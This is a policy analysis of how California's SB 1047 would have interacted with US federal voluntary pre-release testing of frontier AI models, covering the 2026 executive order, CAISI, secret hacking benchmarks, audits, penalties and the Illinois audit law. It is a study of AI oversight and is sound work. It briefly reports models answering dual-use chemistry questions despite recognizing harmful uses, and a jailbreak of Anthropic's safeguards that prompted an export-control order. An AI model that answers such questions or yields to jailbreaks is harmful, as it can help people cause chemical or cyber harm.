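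The stated aims also changed. In 2024 NIST wrote about advancing the science of AI safety "across a range of risk areas". In 2026 it emphasized national security and understanding "the state of international AI competition", alongside voluntary product improvements. The day before the announcement, as Axios noted, there were reports that the administration was considering pre-clearance of new models, but the order President Trump signed four weeks later ruled that out.

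### Executive Order 14409

The order, whose text appears as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), added a second federal route for testing unreleased models. It is dated 2 June 2026 and gave officials 60 days to set up a voluntary framework with four parts:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is working on is a "covered frontier model".
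2. The director of the NSA decides, using a classified benchmark of the model's hacking ability and after consulting other officials.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that organizations such as infrastructure operators can strengthen their defences early.

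The president stated in the order that this part does not authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance. The order also leaves a practical gap, because officials need some way to measure a model before they can designate it, but the access period applies only to models they have already designated.

Suppose the example company plans to give its model to partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. Government access could start on 1 September and last the full 30 days. The company could also hand the model over on 28 September and still meet the terms, because "up to 30 days" sets a maximum but no minimum. Testers might get extra time between the partner and public releases, but the order doesn't guarantee it.

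The order's "covered frontier model" is a very different category from SB 1047's "covered model", despite the similar name. The example company could have worked out its status under SB 1047 from its training budget. Under the order, it has to wait for the result of a test that it may never see, against a threshold that the government keeps secret. Its model could cost $150 million to train and fall short of the threshold, while a much cheaper model with exceptional hacking skills could exceed it.

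The order also changed which federal agencies take the lead. In May, NIST had described CAISI as the industry's primary point of contact for testing. A month later, the president put the Treasury, the NSA and CISA in charge of designing the new scheme and gave NIST a consulting role.

The Congressional Research Service's July 2026 briefing, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, identified three possible gaps: major developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, and the review might be too short to find the risks. It added that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could make those systems a target. Developers that take part might get closer help with security, but they might also face more probing questions about their training data and model design.

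The administration finished the framework on time. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported on 3 August that a White House official had given no immediate details of the metrics or of how the government would report results. Anthropic was invited to discuss the tests the next day. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) said talks on the next steps were already under way. Because the framework stayed secret, companies outside those talks had little information to use in planning.

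There are decent reasons to keep some of this secret. A published hacking benchmark would tell attackers what the government worries about, and developers could train their models to pass it. But secrecy makes mistakes harder to catch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) objected that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside check. It proposed that federally funded research centres with security-cleared staff assess the tests, and that NIST publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. An extra assessor would take time, which is awkward in a 30-day window, but these centres already have secure facilities and Defense Department contracts.

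That seems a reasonable compromise. The argument for secrecy applies to the questions and perhaps to the threshold, but it seems much weaker as a reason to keep the public from knowing which models the government has tested, or for how long.

### Where the testing goes wrong

Late access is hard for outsiders to spot. Possible signs are a caveat about limited time, a missing risk area, or a full report published after the model's release. The Sonnet report came out four weeks after release and the o1 report 13 days after, although both companies had received initial findings before release. These signs are weak, since careful writing also takes time.

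Britain offers a clearer case of delayed access. In September 2026, reports appeared that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until a US review was complete. The UK institute wrote that, according to Anthropic, nobody outside the United States had access to the company's Mythos 5.1 model. In October, a British minister confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He didn't name every model, so it's unclear whether Mythos 5.1 was among them. Such delays could also hurt American testing, because the UK institute did a large share of the joint work in 2024 and 2025.

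The scope of testing can be too narrow. The executive order covers only hacking, so a model that is dangerous in biology but mediocre at cyberattacks would never count as covered, though CAISI could still test it under its own agreement with the developer. Relying on public questions is also a problem, because a model may have seen them in training. The US institute used public question sets for its main biology and hacking tests in 2024.

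FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes 600 questions that CAISI and the company Scale AI developed about chemistry that people could use for good or harm. The data is withheld from developers. Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models, which were generally about 50 percent accurate, with the best near 67 percent. Models usually answered even when they recognized that a question could have a harmful use, which a test limited to openly malicious requests would have missed.

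When o1 came out, OpenAI wrote in its system card, the safety document that accompanies a new model, that the institutes' evaluations were "not included in this report". Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* confirmed that the institutes had tested the upgraded Sonnet. NIST published results within weeks in both cases. In November 2026, however, the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that CAISI no longer published its research, and that members of Congress had begun in August to ask why. Federal car-safety testers, by comparison, publish their crash results and can prescribe standards based on them.

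The same report raised doubts about CAISI's mission and independence. By then CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The name fits a recent executive order, described in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, that told agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". The new name alone proves little, but two anonymous former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's leaders to report to it informally, which is more worrying. Critics feared the administration might soften findings to suit the industry, though the article gave no example of this. Others thought being closer to the president could bring CAISI attention and money.

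CAISI could use more funding, since its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its UK counterpart's. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, his successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. A change of mission would show up in what CAISI tests and what it stops testing, but outsiders can't check either while it publishes nothing.

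A developer may decline testing without the public knowing. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had no announced agreement with CAISI before May 2026, though nothing shows that they had refused one. Meta was not among the five companies NIST named that month. The government publishes no list of tested models, so the public can't tell whether a model passed without publicity or the testers never saw it. Participation can also lapse without an announcement.

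### Whether findings have changed a release

Federal and British testers' findings in 2025 led Anthropic and OpenAI to change their products, and the companies made some of the fixes before releasing the models to the public.

There is no documented case of a company delaying or canceling a release because of findings under the agreements. NIST has said that some of the models it evaluated "remain unreleased", and its findings might be the reason in some cases, but companies keep models back for many reasons, including cost and competition. A company would also have little incentive to announce that government testers had stopped its launch.

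The agreements leave release decisions to the developer, but the government has intervened by other means. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking capabilities. It doesn't explain what legal power the administration used or whether a federal test prompted the decision.

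## Testing for critical harm and deciding on release

Like the federal agreements, SB 1047 would have let the example company decide whether to release its model, but subsections (b) and (c) of section 22603 attached five duties to that decision.

### Five duties before release

The duties applied before the company offered the model for commercial or public use, and before it used the model itself for anything except training, "reasonable evaluation" or compliance with state or federal law. If the example company had used its new model to write the company's own software in August, the duties would have applied then, even if customers did not get the model until November. The federal agreements are tied to public release, so the state deadline could have come months before a federal test.

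By that deadline the company had to:

1. assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm
2. record the tests and results behind that assessment in enough detail for third parties to repeat the procedure, and keep the records for as long as the model was available plus five years
3. take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place
4. take reasonable care to ensure, as far as reasonably possible, that investigators could trace the model's actions, and any critical harm they caused, back to the model
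5. hold the model back if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm.

The assessment covered the model's capabilities, but the ban on release depended on the risk that remained after safeguards. A model might be able to help someone make a nerve agent, yet refuse so reliably that the remaining risk is small. In that case, the company would have had to record the capability but might still have been free to release the model.

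The definition of critical harm excluded harm from publicly available information, so a quiz on dangerous facts would have been a poor test. A better test would give 40 people the model and the internet, give another 40 only the internet, and set both groups a harmless task that needs the same skills as the dangerous one. If 12 people with the model and 11 without it finish, the model adds little for that task. If 25 with the model and 11 without it finish, the model helps substantially, which is a problem for the company.

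A usable record of such a test would include the model version, task, instructions, time limit and scoring rules. The company had to keep this record but did not have to publish it. In a July 2024 letter to a legislative committee, Anthropic (2024) asked for lower expectations of "independently reproducible" testing, arguing that a developer can't describe every later test in detail before a months-long training run. The final bill required the detailed record at the release stage, after the tests, and only "as and when reasonably possible".

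NIST has announced nothing comparable to SB 1047's traceability requirement. A company that runs its model on its own servers could keep logs that link each action to a customer account. If it publishes the weights, other people can run the model without logs, so the bill's qualifier "to the extent reasonably possible" would have mattered a great deal.

Lawmakers tightened SB 1047's ban on releasing dangerous models. An earlier version required developers to "refrain" from releasing them. In its June analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) cited a dictionary definition of "refrain" and concluded that developers arguably only had to try their best. The committee proposed a plain prohibition instead.

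That prohibition does not mention reasonable care. Under a literal reading, a developer that tested carefully but misjudged the risk could still have violated it. A court might have applied it less strictly by asking what a careful developer could have known at the time, since deciding which risks are "unreasonable" requires judgment.

### Whether a federal test would have counted

No court ever interpreted SB 1047, so the answer has to come from the text that the California Legislature passed.

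The company could almost certainly have sent its model to federal testers before meeting the release duties, because government testing is evaluation and is neither commercial nor public use. The bill's earlier wording was less clear, and Anthropic's July letter warned of a "catch-22" in which the bill might prevent outsiders from testing a model until somebody had tested it. The exception for reasonable evaluation seems to remove that problem, even for a version of the model without safeguards. The exception would not have covered giving the model to 100,000 paying customers, even if the company called it a "beta test".

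The federal results probably would not have fulfilled the company's duty, however. Section 22603 made the developer responsible for the assessment, and no clause treated a test by the US AI Safety Institute, or by anyone else, as sufficient. Legislators left this out even though they clearly had the institute in mind, since they told developers to consider its guidance.

A developer could still use other people's work. Its statement of compliance had to give contact details for any third parties it relied on to validate compliance, so lawmakers evidently expected some reliance. The most natural reading is that the developer could have used federal test results as evidence in its assessment but remained responsible for the conclusion.

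| Duty | What a federal test could add | What the company would still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Assess capability | Results in the areas tested | Cover the other critical harms and reach a conclusion |
| Keep records | A method, if the testers share one | Document every test it relied on |
| Apply safeguards | Attacks that expose weaknesses | Build and improve the safeguards |
| Make actions traceable | Nothing announced | All of it |
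| Hold back a dangerous model | Evidence of the risk | Decide, and answer for the decision |

CAISI's tests might not have covered all of SB 1047's critical harms. CAISI mainly evaluates models for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. SB 1047 also covered nuclear and radiological weapons, and serious crimes that a model commits with little human oversight. CAISI may test for some of these without announcing it, but a company could not have assumed that it did.

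Some opponents expected a worse problem, in which the state and federal governments would require different tests. In April 2024 the state's chamber of commerce objected that a new state division would develop its own safety tests and benchmarks, which could conflict with federal rules (CalChamber, 2024). That was a fair objection to the bill at the time, but lawmakers later removed the proposed division, and the final bill let developers choose their tests. The example company could have built one set of hacking tasks, run them itself and offered them to federal testers. It would still have had to write its own records and conclusions, but much of the expensive technical work could have served both purposes.

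Timing would have been harder to reconcile. Suppose SB 1047 were in force and the company, following the federal framework of 2026, planned to give its model to trusted partners on 1 October and to the public on 1 November. The state duties would apply by 1 October, because a partner such as a power company that used the model to find security holes in its own network would be doing more than evaluating the model. The exception for compliance with federal law would hardly help, because the framework is voluntary.

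If the company hands the model to the government on 28 September, testers have three days before the state deadline, and their findings will probably come too late for the assessment. Handing it over on 1 September gives the company a chance to use them. In this case the state duty would have given the company a reason to submit the model for federal testing earlier.

### When the federal results are secret

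Keeping records detailed enough to replicate a federal test would have been fairly easy in 2024, at least for the US institute's main hacking test, which used public challenges and a published method. Classified testing is much harder to reconcile with the bill.

Suppose federal testers run a secret hacking test and tell the example company only that its model scored above the government's threshold. The company doesn't know the questions or the scoring, so nobody could repeat the test from its files. If the company based its assessment on that result, it would seem to have broken the duty to keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the test.

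The company could have argued that it was not "reasonably possible" to record a test it never saw. A court might have accepted that, or it might have held that the phrase excused only practical difficulties in keeping records and that the company should not have relied on a test it couldn't document.

The company had a simpler solution, because the record duty covered only the tests "used in the assessment". It could run its own hacking tests, record them properly and base its conclusion on them. It could still take part in the federal testing, and the secret results would stay out of the file that the state required. Lawyers would probably have recommended this.

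A company could leave a secret federal test result out of its assessment, which works well when its own tests agree with the federal one. If only the federal test found something alarming, the company would still know about it, and the ban applied whenever an unreasonable risk existed, whichever test revealed it. A company that released the model anyway would have had trouble explaining why it ignored a government warning.

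The company's best response to a bad classified finding would be to reproduce it. If the testers can say that the model is unusually good at breaking into industrial control software, for example, the company can write its own tasks in that area and record the results. If secrecy rules prevent the testers from saying even that much, the company has to search without guidance, and it might delay the release over a danger that it can't describe to its auditor or the Attorney General. This seems to be the one real conflict between secret federal testing and the replicable records SB 1047 called for, and it would arise only when the company's own tests could not confirm a bad classified finding.

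Confidential but unclassified results pose fewer problems. A company wouldn't normally breach a promise not to disclose a confidential report by keeping it on file, but it might by showing the report to a state official. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that President Trump's June 2026 order made federal access to models subject to nondisclosure requirements, with the details still to be negotiated. The public therefore can't tell whether those requirements bind only the government or also the company.

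### Who could stop a release

Under SB 1047, the example company would not have needed anyone's approval to release its model. An earlier version of the bill would have required developers, from 2028, to get a certificate from an accredited auditor before using or releasing a covered model, according to the June analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final bill required annual audits instead, and the company could have submitted the statement describing the outcome of its assessment to the Attorney General up to 30 days after release.

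Section 22606 would have allowed the Attorney General to seek an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, for any violation. Only the paragraph on penalties required harm or an imminent threat. In an August letter to Governor Newsom, Anthropic (2024) also said the Attorney General could enforce the whole bill by injunction before any harm had occurred. It called this "a vector for overreach", although it thought the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

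If the example company had announced a Friday launch without doing an assessment, the Attorney General could have asked a judge to postpone the launch until the company did one. But the judge would have wanted evidence, and the state would have had little beyond the safety protocol, because the bill did not require the company to submit test results before release. The most likely source of evidence would have been a whistleblower.

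Federal testers, by contrast, can examine a model before release, but no published term of the agreements lets them block its release. NIST describes any resulting product improvements as voluntary.

Unpublished terms could give testers more power, but the government has not made that easy to check. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the administration declined to produce key documents about the framework, despite an agreement with the nonprofit that had sued for them.

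The federal government has also used export controls, which restrict sending sensitive technology to foreigners, to limit access to frontier models. On 12 June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to make sure it complied. The order was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

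Both models had already reached customers, and Fable 5 had been through federal testing. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the US government, the UK institute and others had helped it test Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total before launch, and that none had found a jailbreak that broadly defeated them. Anthropic understood that the government had since learned of a narrower jailbreak. The company reviewed a demonstration and said it exposed only minor, previously known vulnerabilities, which other public models could also find.

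This is Anthropic's account, and the company had an interest in minimizing the problem. But it shows that taking part in voluntary testing did not protect the company from a later federal order. The procedure was also very different from SB 1047's. Anthropic received a letter at 5:21 p.m. that gave no specific details of the security concern, and it had to act at once. Under the bill, California's Attorney General would have had to identify a violation and persuade a judge.

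### What reasonable care meant in court

Several of the release duties required "reasonable care", which the bill didn't define. Section 22606(b) instead listed four considerations for deciding whether a developer had met the standard:

- the quality of its safety and security protocol
- how faithfully it had followed the protocol
- whether the protocol and its implementation were inferior, comparable or superior to those of developers of comparably powerful models
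- the quality and rigour with which it had investigated, documented, evaluated and managed the risk of critical harm.

All four considerations were "relevant but not conclusive", so the quality of a company's protocol would not have decided a case by itself.

Federal testing isn't on the list, but it would have fitted under the last item. Suppose criminals use the example model to damage a regional power grid and the Attorney General sues. The company shows that federal testers had the model for a month and found four ways around its safeguards, and that it fixed all four before release. That would be good evidence of a serious investigation, and even better if the company could show that its fixes had survived a second round of attacks.

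A clean result with no such history would deserve less weight. The testers may have had little time, and they may not have tested attacks on power grids. A court would also want to know what the developer told them, because a developer that did not disclose a known weakness could hardly rely on the testers' failure to find it.

A bad test result would not automatically have made the company liable. The result would have helped its case if it had delayed the release, repaired the safeguards and tested them again. But if the company had released the model unchanged, the result would have shown that it knew about the danger. That evidence could also have supported a claim for punitive damages, which the bill allowed and which California law generally reserves for malice, oppression or fraud.

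The comparison with other developers might also have made voluntary testing part of the standard. By May 2026 five leading developers had agreements with CAISI. If the example company were the only developer of comparable models to refuse one, the Attorney General could have argued that its precautions were inferior. Ropes & Gray similarly warns, in discussing the June 2026 order, that voluntary frameworks with broad participation tend to become standards of care. But SB 1047 compared protocols and how developers carried them out, so a company with better tests of its own could have had a good answer.

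Secrecy could have kept some of this evidence out of court. A company might have been unable to show a judge classified test results that supported its defence, and the Attorney General might never have seen results that weakened that defence.

### The penalty for the example model

The example company's training run has a market cost of $150 million, so its maximum civil penalty is $15 million (10 percent) for a first violation and $45 million (30 percent) for a later one. Earlier versions of the bill based penalties on all the costs of developing the model except labour. Under those versions, if the company had also spent $50 million on data, the maximum for a first violation would have been $20 million. Morgan Lewis' *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024) reports that August amendments also removed criminal penalties.

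These penalties applied only to violations from 1 January 2026 onwards, and only where there was actual harm, such as injury or theft, or an imminent threat to public safety. The harm did not have to be a critical harm, so a much smaller loss would have been enough if the violation caused it:

| What the company does | What follows | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Releases without keeping replicable test records | Nobody is harmed or in imminent danger | None, though a court could order it to comply |
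| Fails to take reasonable care over safeguards | A thief gets past them and steals $2 million | $15 million |
| Releases despite an unreasonable risk | Police find a group about to use the model against a city's water supply | $15 million |
| Commits another violation after the first | Someone is injured | $45 million |

The bill did not explain how to count violations. If the company failed to take reasonable care over safeguards and also broke the ban on release, and both failures contributed to the same attack, a court might have counted one violation or two. Counting two would have raised the maximum penalty from $15 million to $60 million.

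Even that penalty is small compared with the $500 million in damage at which a cyberattack on critical infrastructure became a critical harm. A court could also have awarded damages and legal fees, and people harmed could still have sued under existing law. For a company that expects a new model to earn more than $15 million a week, an injunction that delayed the launch by a month would have cost more than the maximum penalty for a first violation.

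### Whether liability makes companies less candid

A company that may end up in court has reasons to tell voluntary testers less. If testers report a dangerous flaw in writing and the company still releases the model, the report may become evidence against it. So the company might ask for comments by phone, limit the test to areas where it expects good results, or hand over the model too late for thorough testing. Since the federal agreements set no public minimum for access, the company could probably do all of this and still call itself a full participant.

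The possibility of an injunction makes this concern more serious, because a leaked bad finding might have helped the Attorney General stop the launch.

The law firm Ropes & Gray warns that companies sharing information about software vulnerabilities through the government's new AI clearinghouse should consider whether an opponent could later subpoena it. A 2015 federal law may protect some of that sharing. SB 1047 had no special protection for what a developer told federal testers. An early version did, however, tell the proposed state division to set up confidential forums where developers could share good practice, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis.

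Anthropic argued in its August letter, however, that liability can reward testing if courts consider how carefully a company behaved. Because the bill tied liability to the quality of a company's safety protocol, it said, developers would have an incentive to write protocols that worked. In July, Anthropic had asked lawmakers to make protocol quality a factor in judging reasonable care, and the final bill did so. Its support carries some weight because the law would have applied to Anthropic too, although the company may also have expected the law to burden less careful competitors more.

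Avoiding federal testers would have given a company little legal protection under SB 1047, because it would still have had to test the model and keep the results for years. A federal test would have added legal risk only if it found problems that the company's own tests had missed. Those are the problems a careful company most wants to know about before release, since an attacker may find them later.

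The reply seems stronger than the worry on whether a company would test, but weaker on how much it would disclose. A court can see that a company invited federal testers, but it will have more trouble seeing what the company withheld from them. Legislators could have encouraged candour by barring the use of voluntary disclosures to federal testers as evidence, while leaving the company liable for the underlying danger. But a company could then have kept its most damaging documents out of court by sending them to the testers first.

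SB 1047 never took effect, so there is no direct evidence of whether its duties would have discouraged voluntary testing. Anthropic and OpenAI gave federal and British testers generous access in 2025, before California had any frontier AI law in force. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and that May the two companies kept their renegotiated agreements and three others joined. State duties evidently did not drive developers out of voluntary testing. But SB 53 doesn't ban the release of a dangerous model, so companies have less to fear from a bad test result than they would have had under SB 1047. The number of agreements also doesn't show how open the companies are.

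Conflict with the federal government hasn't ended cooperation. Anthropic renegotiated its agreement during a dispute with the Pentagon, which had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. Two lawsuits were unresolved at the time, Tom's Hardware reported.

The export-control order could affect how candid developers are with the federal government more than anything in SB 1047 does. It isn't known whether the jailbreak that prompted the order came from official testing. But companies have now seen the government cut off foreign users' access to a model over a reported flaw, without a court hearing first, and they may be more careful about which flaws they report to it. Comparing what developers told CAISI before and after June 2026 would help show whether the order had this effect, but neither CAISI nor the companies publish those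 exchanges.

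## Certifying compliance and being audited

After the example company released its model, SB 1047 would have required a senior officer to certify that the company had complied with section 22603, and an outside auditor to check its compliance. The federal agreements, as NIST announced them, include neither requirement.

### The statement of compliance

The California Legislature required the chief technology officer, or a more senior corporate officer, to sign the statement, so a company could not have left it to a compliance manager. It went to the Attorney General and had to contain at least:

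1. an assessment of the critical harms the model might reasonably cause or materially enable, along with the outcome of the capability assessment done before release
2. an assessment of the risk that following the safety protocol would not be enough to prevent those harms
3. a description of how the officer had verified compliance, including the materials the officer had reviewed, the testing behind the statement, and contact details for any third parties "relied upon to validate compliance".

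SB 1047 would have required an officer to certify that the company had followed the rules and, in the same document, assess how its plan might still fail. That assessment would have been uncomfortable to write. If criminals later exploited a weakness the officer had described, the statement would prove that the company had known about it, but omitting a known weakness would have made the statement misleading. The officer would also have had to tell the Attorney General how diligent they had been, even if they had read only a two-page summary.

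The first statement was due within 30 days of the model's release, or of its first use for anything beyond training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance. After that, the company had to submit one every year for as long as the model remained in commercial or public use. The company did not have to submit an initial statement for a modified version of the model if it had already submitted one for the original.

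Legislators exempted the safety protocol and the audit report from California's public records law, but not the statement of compliance. A journalist could have requested a copy of the statement, although the law's general exemptions might have covered parts of it. The bill did not require the officer to sign under penalty of perjury, and it set no personal penalty for signing a false statement.

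Suppose federal testers had spent a month with the example model and the officer had relied on their findings. The statement would have had to describe that testing. It is less clear whether it also had to name the US AI Safety Institute as a third party, since federal testers measure models and don't check whether companies obey state law. If the officer cited their results as evidence that the safeguards were adequate, though, a careful lawyer would probably have listed the institute. The Attorney General would then have known to contact it, but nothing in the bill obliged a federal agency to answer, and the unpublished memoranda may limit what it can tell a state.

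### The annual audit

From 1 January 2026, developers had to retain a third-party auditor every year to check independently whether they complied with section 22603. The auditor could see unredacted materials where the work required it, and had to produce a report with four parts:

- a detailed assessment of the steps the developer had taken to comply
- any instances of noncompliance, with recommendations for improvement
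- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance had real authority
- the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The bill then required the developer to publish the report and send a copy to the Attorney General, who could ask for the unredacted version. The developer could redact the report only on the same grounds as the safety protocol, which did not include avoiding embarrassment, so a company whose auditor found that it had broken the law would usually have had to publish that finding. However, the bill set no deadline for publication, so a company could have delayed publishing an unfavorable report for a while.

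Auditors who broke the audit rules deliberately or recklessly could also have been fined up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later violations, with a maximum of $10 million for related violations. Unlike the developer's civil penalties, these fines did not depend on harm. If the example company had skipped a required test and its auditor had knowingly hidden this, the auditor could have been fined. The company could have faced only a court order, unless the missing test had led to harm or an imminent threat.

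Three cross-references in these provisions look wrong. Section 22603(e)(2) requires auditors to follow regulations issued under subdivision (d) of section 11547.6 of the Government Code, but subdivision (d) concerns computing thresholds and the auditing rules are in subdivision (e). The penalty clause applies to auditors who violate the paragraph on publishing the report, which is the developer's job. Legislators almost certainly meant the next paragraph, which forbids auditors to misrepresent anything material. And the $50,000 limit, as written, applies to a first violation of the section on computing clusters. A court would probably have read all three as lawmakers evidently intended, though an auditor could have contested a fine based on the literal wording.

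### How a model can pass and its developer fail

A federal evaluator needs access to the model to measure what it can do and how well its safeguards hold. An auditor mostly needs files and interviews to check whether a company did what the law and its own protocol require.

The example company's checkable protocol requires four biology tests during training and sets a 60 percent limit and a 24-hour deadline for stopping. Suppose federal testers examine the finished model and find that it gives a would-be bioweapon maker almost nothing beyond what a search engine would. The auditor then asks for the four test results and gets three, because the team was behind schedule and skipped the test at 10^26 operations. The head of safety learns this from the auditor. Although the model passed the federal tests, the company has not complied with the bill, which required it to implement its protocol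 as written.

Conversely, an auditor could give the company a clean report for a year in which its model did badly. Suppose the company runs all four tests, and the model scores 64 percent on the third. The head of safety stops training nine hours later, signs a risk assessment and lets training resume. Before release, federal testers discover that the model is alarmingly good at breaking into the software that runs water treatment plants. The company withholds the model and spends two months building better safeguards.

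Neither kind of check can replace the other. Showing the auditor the excellent federal biology results would not have excused the company's missing test. The Attorney General also could not have learned from a clean audit whether the model could attack a water system.

SB 1047's audit covered all of section 22603, including the duties of reasonable care and the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Signed documents alone would not have shown whether a risk was unreasonable, so the auditor would also have needed test results. The federal results could have been among the best available, if the company was free to share them. An auditor without a security clearance could not have seen any that were classified.

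### A calendar for the example model

Suppose that the company trains its model in 2025 and releases it on 1 March 2026. Any pre-deployment testing by the federal institute takes place before that date. The state calendar looks like this:

| Date | What falls due |
|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | The annual audit duty begins, and applies to the company even though the model is unreleased |
| 1 March 2026 | Public release, with the pre-release assessment, records and safeguards already in place |
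| 31 March 2026 | Last day for the first statement of compliance |
| 31 December 2026 | Last day to retain an auditor for 2026, if "annually" means once in each calendar year |
| 1 January 2027 | The state's first binding auditing rules |
| 31 March 2027 | Second statement of compliance, if the year runs from the first deadline |
| During 2027 | Second audit, and the first under the state's rules if they arrive on time |

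The officer would have had to sign the first statement up to nine months before the bill required the company to hire an auditor, though a cautious officer might have wanted an audit first. If the company's engineers had started using the model for their ordinary work on 15 January, the first statement would have been due on 14 February, about two weeks before the public release.

The audits would also have started a year before the rules for them were due. During 2026 an auditor would have had to follow "best practices for auditors". General practices, such as sampling records and keeping written evidence, would have carried over from other industries, but nobody had agreed on practices specific to frontier AI, such as how to judge whether a test for dangerous capabilities was good enough. The state could hardly have finished its rules much sooner, because a new Board of Frontier Models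 had to approve them and its nine members were to take office only in January 2026, but lawmakers could have started the audits a year later.

### Arguments over mandatory audits

The main argument for audits in 2024 was that outsiders couldn't tell whether companies followed their own safety plans. Without audits, the Attorney General could have read the full protocol but would have had no routine way to check whether anyone followed it. An auditor with access to internal files could have quickly discovered that the biology test was missing.

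The obvious objection to these audits is that the company chooses and pays its auditor, who would like to be hired again the next year. SB 1047 dealt with this only partly. It required a signature, publication and penalties, but it left the rules on independence to the 2027 regulations and did not itself forbid an auditor to own shares in the client. According to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), a Utah legislator said in December 2026 that his colleagues were still considering whether to make audits mandatory and how to prevent conflicts of interest when companies select their own auditors. Companies also pay their financial auditors, but the usual response has been stricter rules on independence, and few people propose abolishing the audits.

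An audit would also have given the signing officer better evidence than the word of subordinates. But companies learn what auditors look for and may tidy their files instead of improving their tests. The requirement to assess internal controls partly addressed this, because an auditor who interviews staff can often tell whether a head of safety has ever stopped anything.

The most practical objection was that there were too few qualified auditors. A good auditor of a frontier developer needs to understand both auditing and frontier models, and most people with the technical knowledge worked for the companies, hoped to, or had recently left. In November 2026, more than two years after the bill passed, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues still wrote that California would need to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

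Supporters had two decent replies. First, the bill would have covered only a few companies at first, each needing one audit a year, and an ordinary auditing firm with some hired technical help could do much of the work, which consisted of comparing dated records with written promises. Second, firms have little reason to train AI auditors until companies are required to hire them, so waiting for enough auditors might have meant waiting indefinitely. These replies are more convincing about checking compliance with a protocol than about deciding whether a model's release was unreasonably risky.

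The shortage of qualified auditors also makes it harder to keep them independent. When California legislators later wrote rules for AI auditors, an early draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. In the final version, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not seek or accept such a job while taking part in the audit. Legislators may have feared that a longer ban would deter the few qualified people, although other explanations are possible.

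Another objection is that lawmakers first have to define what an audit would measure and what standard companies would have to meet. Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, made this point on the panel that Keith covered and suggested drawing on bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. SB 1047 partly met this objection by mandating protocols with objective requirements that an outsider could readily check. But it had no comparable standard for reasonable care, so two competent auditors could have read the same file and disagreed about whether a developer had taken it.

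Companies could also have objected to showing auditors their unredacted security plans, because the plans could then be stolen from the auditor. The bill limited auditors' access to what they needed but contained nothing about security precautions. A company could presumably have required precautions in its contract with the auditor, as long as they did not block the audit.

The case for requiring audits seems stronger than the case for starting them in 2026. If lawmakers had delayed audits until the rules were ready, officers would still have had to sign compliance statements in the meantime, and the first auditors would have known what the state expected of them.

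### Audit laws since the veto

By the time Newsom signed SB 53 in 2025, the audit requirement had been removed. Large developers must describe how they use outside assessors, but a company that makes little use of them can comply by saying so. New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, doesn't require audits either, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

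Illinois brought them back. Its legislature passed SB 315 in May 2026 by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House, as LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records, and the governor signed it that July. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from disclosure towards outside verification and compares it with the audits in the European Union's Digital Services Act. The text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* shows how far it differs from SB 1047:

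| | SB 1047 | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| First audits | 2026 | 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later |
| Who needs one | Any developer of a covered model | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million |
| What the auditor reports | Compliance with all of section 22603 | Whether the developer "substantially complied", with any material deviations and the reasons for them |
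| Independence | Left mostly to regulations | No financial interest in either direction; the fee may not depend on the result |
| Security limits on the auditor | None stated | The developer may restrict note-taking and copying and require review on its premises |
| Publication | Redacted report, no deadline | Summary and redacted report within 30 days |
| What state officials can see | Full report on request | Redacted report |

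Illinois lawmakers settled several questions that California had left to regulators. They also require the audit report to disclose the auditor's methods, personnel and conflicts of interest, which should help readers judge how far to trust a clean result.

The public may still learn less from the Illinois audit than it would have from SB 1047's. The auditor checks whether a company wrote a framework, followed it and published the required reports. As under SB 53, the framework only has to describe the company's approach, so an auditor will have trouble finding deviations from a vague framework. The act also doesn't ban the release of dangerous models, so the auditor has no such rule to check against.

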